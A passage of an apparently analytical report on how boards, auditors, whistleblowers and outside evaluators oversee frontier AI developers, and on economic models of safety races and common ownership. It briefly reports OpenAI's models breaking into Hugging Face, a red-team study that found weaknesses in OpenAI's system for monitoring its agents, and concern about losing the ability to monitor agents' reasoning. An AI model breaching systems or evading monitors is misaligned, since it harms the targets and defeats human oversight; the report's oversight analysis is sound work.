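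Meta is the clearest example of a founder being able to ignore quarterly results. It spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) fell to minus $2.1 billion, from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Zuckerberg has used this freedom to invest faster. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. At his present stake, he would bear about $27 billion of a $200 billion loss, and the other shareholders the rest.

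Zuckerberg has also shown how quickly a controller can change a company's policy. In 2024 he argued that publishing Meta's models openly was good for safety. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The later position may well be more cautious, but Meta's other shareholders could not have required it, and they could not stop him from changing his mind again.

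## How does a board learn what management knows?

A board can hold back a dangerous model only if it knows the model is dangerous, and directors get most of their information about a model from the executives who want to release it. Management chooses the tests, interprets the results, writes the risk report and briefs the board. Schuett (2023) calls this a principal-agent problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but outside directors work only part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear.

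Executives can mislead a board without lying to it. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and Schuett notes that they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not, because they want to release the model. If the company has promised to pause whenever its safeguards fall short, staff also have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Management correctly reports every safe model as safe, but its tests miss half of the dangerous ones, so it reports those as safe too. After a reassuring report, a director should put the chance of danger at

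$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%$$

A second opinion is worth little unless the reviewer can look at things that management did not choose to show. If the reviewer only rereads management's tests, they miss the same dangerous models that management missed, and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 5.3%. If the reviewer instead runs unrelated tests that also miss half of the dangerous models, two reassuring reports lower that chance to 2.7%.

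### Gaps in what OpenAI's directors knew

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. For example, she said he had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's venture fund. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Toner also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, responded by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing.

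Directors would eventually have heard about the fund or a product launch from someone else, but a skipped safety review may leave no trace outside the company. The journalist Keach Hagey describes two such incidents in her 2025 book about Altman. In one, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the outside directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

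The directors learned the truth by asking for documents in one case and by luck in the other. The table shows four ways to check management's account more systematically.

| Channel | Who appoints it | What it sees | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, usually through its audit committee | Documents, meetings and staff across the company | The board |
| Board safety committee | The board; at OpenAI, the Foundation's board | What management provides and what the committee asks for | The full board |
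| Staff | Management, which can also dismiss them | Their own work, often in more detail than any executive | Managers, and sometimes directors, regulators or the public |
| Outside evaluators | The company they evaluate | What the company agrees to show them | The company and, if their contract allows, the public |

### Internal audit and board committees

Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board instead of management. Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". Product teams manage the risks they create, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that report.

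At an AI developer, internal auditors could examine how the company decides which abilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff serve the purpose of the published safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit team, though they may have had one without announcing it. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.

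Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Finding such auditors may be the hardest problem to fix, because most internal auditors know accounting and compliance, and the few people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a poor one can earn far more building models. A developer that paid its auditors in shares, as it pays everyone else, would also give them a reason to dislike delays.

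A safety committee has more authority than an auditor but usually less time. At OpenAI, the committee's requests for more information have delayed releases, but the committee has to know what to ask. At Anthropic, it is unclear which decisions must reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

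### Staff who speak up

An employee who ran a test usually knows its weaknesses better than a director who reads a summary of it. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep such knowledge to themselves. The news site Vox revealed that month that OpenAI asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or disclose that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

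Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms, told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. If Altman's account is right, the chief executive did not know what his company was making people sign, so a board that relied on him could not have known either. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts.

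Taking concerns to the board can be risky for employees. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had sent some directors a memo about weak security, that the company had reprimanded him for it, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it had fired him for raising these concerns.

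### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

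Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three wrote to OpenAI's board and its safety committee, among others, and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

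OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The company did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

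Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published, and both could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed to find out, but it would have to examine the evidence itself rather than rely on management's summary of the investigation, because management fired the researchers and would be judging its own decision.

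The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues don't know which conduct OpenAI considered unacceptable. If an employee has $5 million of unvested shares and sees a 10% chance of being dismissed for reporting a problem, the expected loss from reporting it is $500,000. The employee bears that loss alone, while most of the benefits of the report go to other people.

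### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the law's safety rules. They are also protected if they report that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee proves that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

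SB 53 is also meant to get information to the board. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and send them monthly updates on any investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a skipped review would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. METR is also not on the list of permitted recipients, so SB 53 would not protect the conversations that Korbak says OpenAI gave as its reason for firing him. It might protect his internal warnings, if he reasonably believed that what he described met the law's definition of danger.

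SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they mainly help staff who work in the EU. Anthropic's listing brought its employees under a US federal law that protects people who report suspected securities fraud. A researcher who thought the company had misled investors about a model could use that law even if nobody's life was at risk.

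### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check whether the evidence behind a risk report supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. A director who trusted the report alone would have reached the right conclusion partly by luck.

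In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

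The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate, which was just below two. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board could easily receive a similar summary, in which every sentence is defensible but the uncertainty is left out.

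METR also made its own estimate, using about 15 staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

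Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's full report at about 100 pages and reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes an even stronger case.

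### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

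This argument is good, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Economists have shown that when a seller could easily prove that a product is good, buyers should treat silence as bad news. That reasoning fails when the seller has an innocent reason for silence, as Anthropic does. There are safety and commercial reasons to redact the same paragraphs, so readers cannot tell which motive led to the redactions. They can at least see that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, because METR published its finding two weeks before the company's stock market listing.

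Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates security risks. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

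These are reasons to keep information from the public and rivals, but they are weak reasons to keep it from the board. Directors already handle confidential information and owe the company a duty of loyalty. Delaware law lets them inspect the company's records for purposes related to their job, so Anthropic's directors can ask to read METR's unredacted report. The trustees who choose most of those directors represent a stockholder, so their right to inspect records is narrower unless their agreement with Anthropic broadens it.

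### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies in an essay that called for slower development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, which METR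 can publicly dispute without revealing what was redacted.

These terms are better than METR's previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but redacted nothing. The November assessment began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it, according to McCandlish, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new rules will work.

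Other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the highest tier. The article also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

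OpenAI promised similar access, but on 9 October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The relationship did not end at once. METR's *Updates* lists a study, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. Evaluators can therefore tell a board about problems that management has not noticed, as well as those it has failed to pass on.

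### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But an AI developer, unlike a bank, can choose its examiners and end their access. METR takes no payment for its assessments and announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, so it does not need AI companies' money. However, it needs their cooperation, because it would have much less to evaluate without access to their models. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it this access and free use of the models.

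Dependence does not seem to have made METR timid so far, since it has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and still received more access. The same may not be true of every evaluator. METR has a reputation to protect and donors who pay it to be critical. Accenture, which is also working with Anthropic on evaluations, sells services that help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

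## How can the incentives of owners and managers change competition between companies?

A company will often change its plans if it expects a rival to expand or to release a model early. That expectation depends partly on what the rival's managers want, so incentives inside one company can change decisions at another. Owners can exploit this by giving managers goals other than profit alone, a practice economists call strategic delegation.

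### Rewarding sales to make a rival retreat

In 1985, the economist John Vickers showed that a company whose manager pursues something other than profit can earn more profit than one whose manager pursues only profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd analyzed what happens when owners reward managers for revenue as well as profit.

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each owner tells a manager to maximise

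$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{revenue}$$

Costs aren't subtracted from revenue, so a manager who puts weight α on profit and the rest on revenue acts as if a unit that costs 40 cost only 40α. If α is 0.7, the manager acts as if a unit cost 28, and makes more units than if only profit counted.

| Weight on profit | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
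|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at both companies | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.7 at A, 1 at B | 28 | 16 | 56 | 448 | 256 |
| 0.7 at both companies | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

When only A's owner rewards revenue, B's manager expects A to produce more and cuts B's output to 16. A's profit rises by 48. But B's owner can also reward revenue, which raises B's profit from 256 to 288. Once both contracts put a weight of 0.7 on profit, neither owner can gain by changing their own contract, and both earn less than if they had both rewarded only profit. Customers gain more from the lower price than the companies lose, so society benefits overall unless each extra unit causes more than 16 in harm to outsiders.

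The tactic works only if the rival's manager knows about the contract. If A's owner kept it secret, B would still make 20 units, A's manager would make 26, and A would earn 364 instead of 400. American executive pay partly fits this. Companies tie pay to revenue more often when committing to compete aggressively would be more valuable, but only where they credibly disclose their pay packages.

The result reverses when companies set prices for somewhat different products. Suppose each company's sales equal 100, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and a unit again costs 40. Managers who maximise profit charge 60, and each company earns 800. But an owner gains from hiring a manager who keeps the price high, because the rival will respond by raising its own. In equilibrium, both owners slightly penalise revenue, with weights of about 1.07 on profit and −0.07 on revenue. The price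 rises to 61.8 and each company earns 833. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found the same contrast. Strategic delegation therefore helps customers if companies respond to a rival's higher output by cutting their own, and hurts them if companies respond to a rival's higher price by raising theirs.

The effect also depends on the number of companies. With ten companies in the first example, the equilibrium weight on profit would be 0.87, and Fershtman and Judd show that it approaches 1 as the number grows. The owner of a monopoly also puts all the weight on profit, because there is no rival to influence. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the effect could be large there.

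No study has tested whether the owners of AI developers use incentives this way, but the theory suggests one reason investors might accept a founder known for wanting growth. According to Fershtman and Judd, an owner can get the same effect as an incentive contract by hiring someone already inclined to compete hard. When Mark Zuckerberg says he would rather overspend on AI than move too slowly, rivals learn how Meta is likely to respond to them, and his control of the company gives them good reason to believe him. However, Meta's other shareholders benefit only if rivals then build less. If rivals build more to keep up, those shareholders bear the cost of his ambition and of the race it encourages.

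### Owners with stakes in rivals

Common ownership can lead managers to give some weight to a rival's profit. In the first example, if each manager maximises their own company's profit plus 0.2 times the rival's, each company makes 18.75 units, the price rises from 60 to 62.5, and each company earns about 422 instead of 400.

An owner with shares in only one company would want the rival's manager, but not their own, to behave this way. Fershtman and Judd also warn that basing a manager's pay on a rival's profit might be illegal, because it would make collusion easier. Miller and Pazgal studied managers whose goals do combine the two companies' profits in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (2001). They found that if owners have enough control over these goals, the outcome is the same whether managers compete on price or on quantity.

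The standard way to calculate the weight on a rival's profit comes from a paper that Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000. They assume that a manager serves each investor in proportion to that investor's control over the company:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i \text{control}_i \times \text{stake in the rival}_i}{\sum_i \text{control}_i \times \text{stake in this company}_i}$$

For example, a founder might own 40% of company A and none of B, while a fund owns 20% of each and A's other shareholders are too small to matter. If control matches ownership, A's manager puts a weight of 0.04 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.2 on B's profit. If the fund's shares carry no votes and it has no other influence, the weight is zero. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic but few votes at Anthropic, so on this theory their shares alone should hardly reduce Anthropic's competition with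 OpenAI. Their contracts might give them more influence.

Most of the evidence on common ownership comes from other industries. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that American airline tickets cost 3% to 7% more on the average route than they would if the airlines had separate owners. The main weakness of their measure is that it combined investors' stakes with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. If demand surges on a route, the largest airline may raise its fares and still gain a larger share of passengers, so the measure can rise along with prices even if ownership hasn't changed. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two components and found that the link with prices came from the market shares, not the ownership stakes.

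Critics also asked how a fund manager with a few percent of an airline could change its fares. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz offered an answer in 2023. They found that top executives' wealth depends less on their company's performance when its owners also hold more of its competitors. An executive with weak incentives may do less to cut costs and win customers, so the investor could influence prices without discussing them. But in 2021, Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry re-examined several methods that researchers use to detect the effects of common ownership, including studies of mergers between fund managers. They found little robust evidence that common ownership changes what companies do, and attributed the earlier results to other causes, such as the uneven impact of the 2008 financial crisis.

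This evidence is too disputed to show that common ownership usually raises prices, and we can conclude even less from it about AI. If Antón and colleagues are right about the mechanism, it should be weak at AI developers, which pay their staff largely in their own shares. An investor who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to compete less would be unlikely to pay either company's engineers that way, because shares reward them for their own company's success.

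### A model of a safety race

Both theories are about prices and output, and neither includes the possibility that hurrying causes a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, built a simple model that does. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is

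- 1 if it wins and the AI works,
- 1 − *e* if another team wins and the AI works,
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
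|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

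The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stays put as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

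so the leader can afford safety of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Close races are dangerous, and teams that cannot see how close they are do not react to it.

### Where governance enters the race

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team as a single decision-maker, so their model has no owners, managers or boards. But enmity describes how a decision-maker ranks three outcomes, and governance can change who makes the decisions. The calculations in the table below are inferences from the model, and no study has tested them. They assume that there are two companies, that each knows the other's capabilities, that μ = 1, and that both undergo the same change in governance.

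| Change at both companies | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A founder takes over from shareholders, and values being first as much as the money from winning | 0.5 → 0.75 | 42% → 56% |
| A mission guardian takes over, and counts a disaster as a loss as large as the gain from winning | 1 → 0.5 | 67% → 42% |
| Common owners make each company put a weight of 0.2 on the other's profit | 1 → 0.8 | 67% → 59% |

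The founder's private benefit raises enmity because only the winner receives it. The guardian's concern for outsiders lowers enmity because it makes losing to a rival seem minor compared with a disaster.

It also matters which company has the guardian. How much care the leader takes depends on how tempted the runner-up is to overtake it, so only the runner-up's enmity matters. In this version of the model, a guardian at the leading company alone would change nothing, while a guardian at the second-place company alone would let the leader take more care without losing its lead. This may weaken the hope that the most safety-minded developer can make the race safer by getting in front.

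Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, come closest to testing the effect of shared ownership. They extend a model of competition between AI teams so that the winner must give part of its profit to good causes. They show that this lowers effective enmity and makes every team safer, because it reduces how much a team gains by winning rather than losing. A stake in a rival should have a similar effect, since the loser would receive part of the winner's profit. However, the pledge in their model is binding, whereas an investor's stake changes a company's behaviour only if its managers care about that investor's interests.

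### Whether rivals slow down in return

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, so a company that slows down may lead others to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this with two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is the companies' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. In the simplest case the hazard λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on two thresholds:

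- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two companies level with safety research cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, endless racing is not stable, but pacing is.
- In between, either can last.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if companies count some of the harm to society, as a mission guardian should make them do. A manager's pride in having the best model would probably make pacing harder. If it raised α to 3 at both companies, the thresholds would rise to 1 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.9 would be too low to sustain pacing.

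Secrecy is dangerous here, which appears to contradict the earlier model. If a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can break an understanding with its rival and build a larger lead before the rival responds. Companies that know how close they are in a race may be tempted to cut corners, but information also lets them detect cheating. Detecting cheating seems more important for AI developers, because they make decisions repeatedly over many years.

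Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more companies, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, companies race even though each expects to lose from reaching human-level AI. Dziuda explains that dropping out would not protect a company from a disaster that a rival caused (UChicago Harris, 2026). The model also suggests that if one company credibly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too.

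In strategic delegation, an owner can reward a manager for sales so that rivals expect aggressive competition. An owner could also use delegation to make rivals expect restraint, by giving power to a cautious guardian. Either arrangement works only if rivals can see it and believe it. They may not believe a chief executive's promise to slow down, because the same person can break it, but they might if a board could block the next release. Applying strategic delegation to AI developers in this way is an inference.

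If one developer slows down, its rivals might not slow down much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists. It assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the three agreed on the pace that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If only one developer adopted that pace, the others would cut the share of their computing used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

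Developers race in this model because each bears only a third of the hazard added by its speed but gets the full increase in its own chance of winning. A racing developer will accept another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the joint rule, 0.25 points would be enough. Gan does not add a weight on rivals' payoffs, but a weight of 0.2 on each rival's payoff would lower the racing developer's threshold to about 4.8 points. Judging by the paper's results for similar values, the risk of catastrophe would then be roughly 50%.

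These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan set how strongly the prize rewards speed to make the racers put half their computing into research, so the model cannot show that real developers race because of such a reward. The assumed size of the prize also affects how rivals respond to each other. With three evenly matched developers, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

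Behavioural evidence is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which unsafe development was faster. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. These results support the idea that caution can spread between rivals, but they also suggest that a company that slows down and loses its lead may become less careful later. Company boards might behave differently from participants in a game because they can have months to deliberate.

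### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make it easier for companies to develop AI carefully in the expectation that others will do the same. The last column is this report's inference about how governance might affect each one.

| Condition | What it means | How governance might help |
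|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies believe that others will keep their word | Directors who can check and enforce a promise |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Owners with stakes in several developers |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and others do not | Cash reserves, and few fixed bills to pay |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting others' caution | Managers with no personal stake in being first |
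| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | Directors who count harm to outsiders |

Low exposure may be the hardest condition for frontier developers to meet, because they have committed years in advance to buying computing power and need revenue to pay for it. Shared downside may be the easiest, at least for catastrophes large enough to ruin every company.

Askell and colleagues deliberately study a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to race. They also assume that companies care only about profit, and call this a kind of worst case because other motives will rarely work against responsible development. That claim seems too optimistic. A founder who wants to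 be remembered for building the first superhuman AI has a reason to rush besides profit.

### The dilemma of common ownership

If common ownership softens competition, it could make both a race safer and products more expensive. In the earlier examples, a weight of 0.2 on the rival's profit costs customers about 97 and earns the two companies about 44 together, for a net loss of 53. In the race model, the same weight lowers the risk of disaster by 8 percentage points. The trade is worth making if a disaster would cost more than about 660. If the higher prices lasted for ten years, that threshold would rise to about 6,600. The two models measure different things, so the figures only illustrate the choice, but they suggest that common ownership should appeal more to people who think AI could cause a catastrophe than to people who think it is an ordinary product.

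Weaker competition may not make ordinary products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, so an investor who owned all of them would want them to invest less. The supplier may invest too little in any case, because it does not receive the full benefit of making the language model safer.

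Common owners might also want a new technology to reach the market sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it first. When testing is accurate, the advantage of being first can make both launch too early, and an investor who owned both would have them wait. But when testing is poor and the two systems are likely to have the same flaws, each company may prefer to let the other launch first and learn from what happens. An owner of both could then earn more by having them launch immediately. This might be dangerous because the companies in the model pay for only part of the harm they cause.

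Several investors with stakes in rival AI developers also sell them computing, so they can profit from the developers' extra spending even when it lowers the developers' value. If a race makes every developer buy more chips, such a supplier may prefer the race, while an investment fund that holds the same shares but sells no chips would want the developers to slow down.

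## What have AI companies done when safety and competition conflicted?

Several frontier developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system first. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a comparable exception in a footnote. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack,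 and a model is less likely to do so once a rival's model can enable the same attack.

The argument for these clauses is reasonable. Suppose two companies each sell a model that criminals could misuse, and strong safeguards cost a company 10. If neither company has safeguards, criminals do 40 of harm. If only one has them, most criminals switch to the other company's model and the harm falls only to 36. If both do, it falls to zero. A company acting alone would spend 10 to prevent 4 of harm, while a company whose rival has safeguards would spend 10 to prevent 36. So even a company that gives full weight to outsiders' losses should pay for safeguards only if it expects its rival to do the same. If each expects the other not to, criminals do 40 of harm that the two companies could have prevented for 20.

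A mission guardian who reasons this way could therefore reach the same decision as an owner who cares only about profit.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

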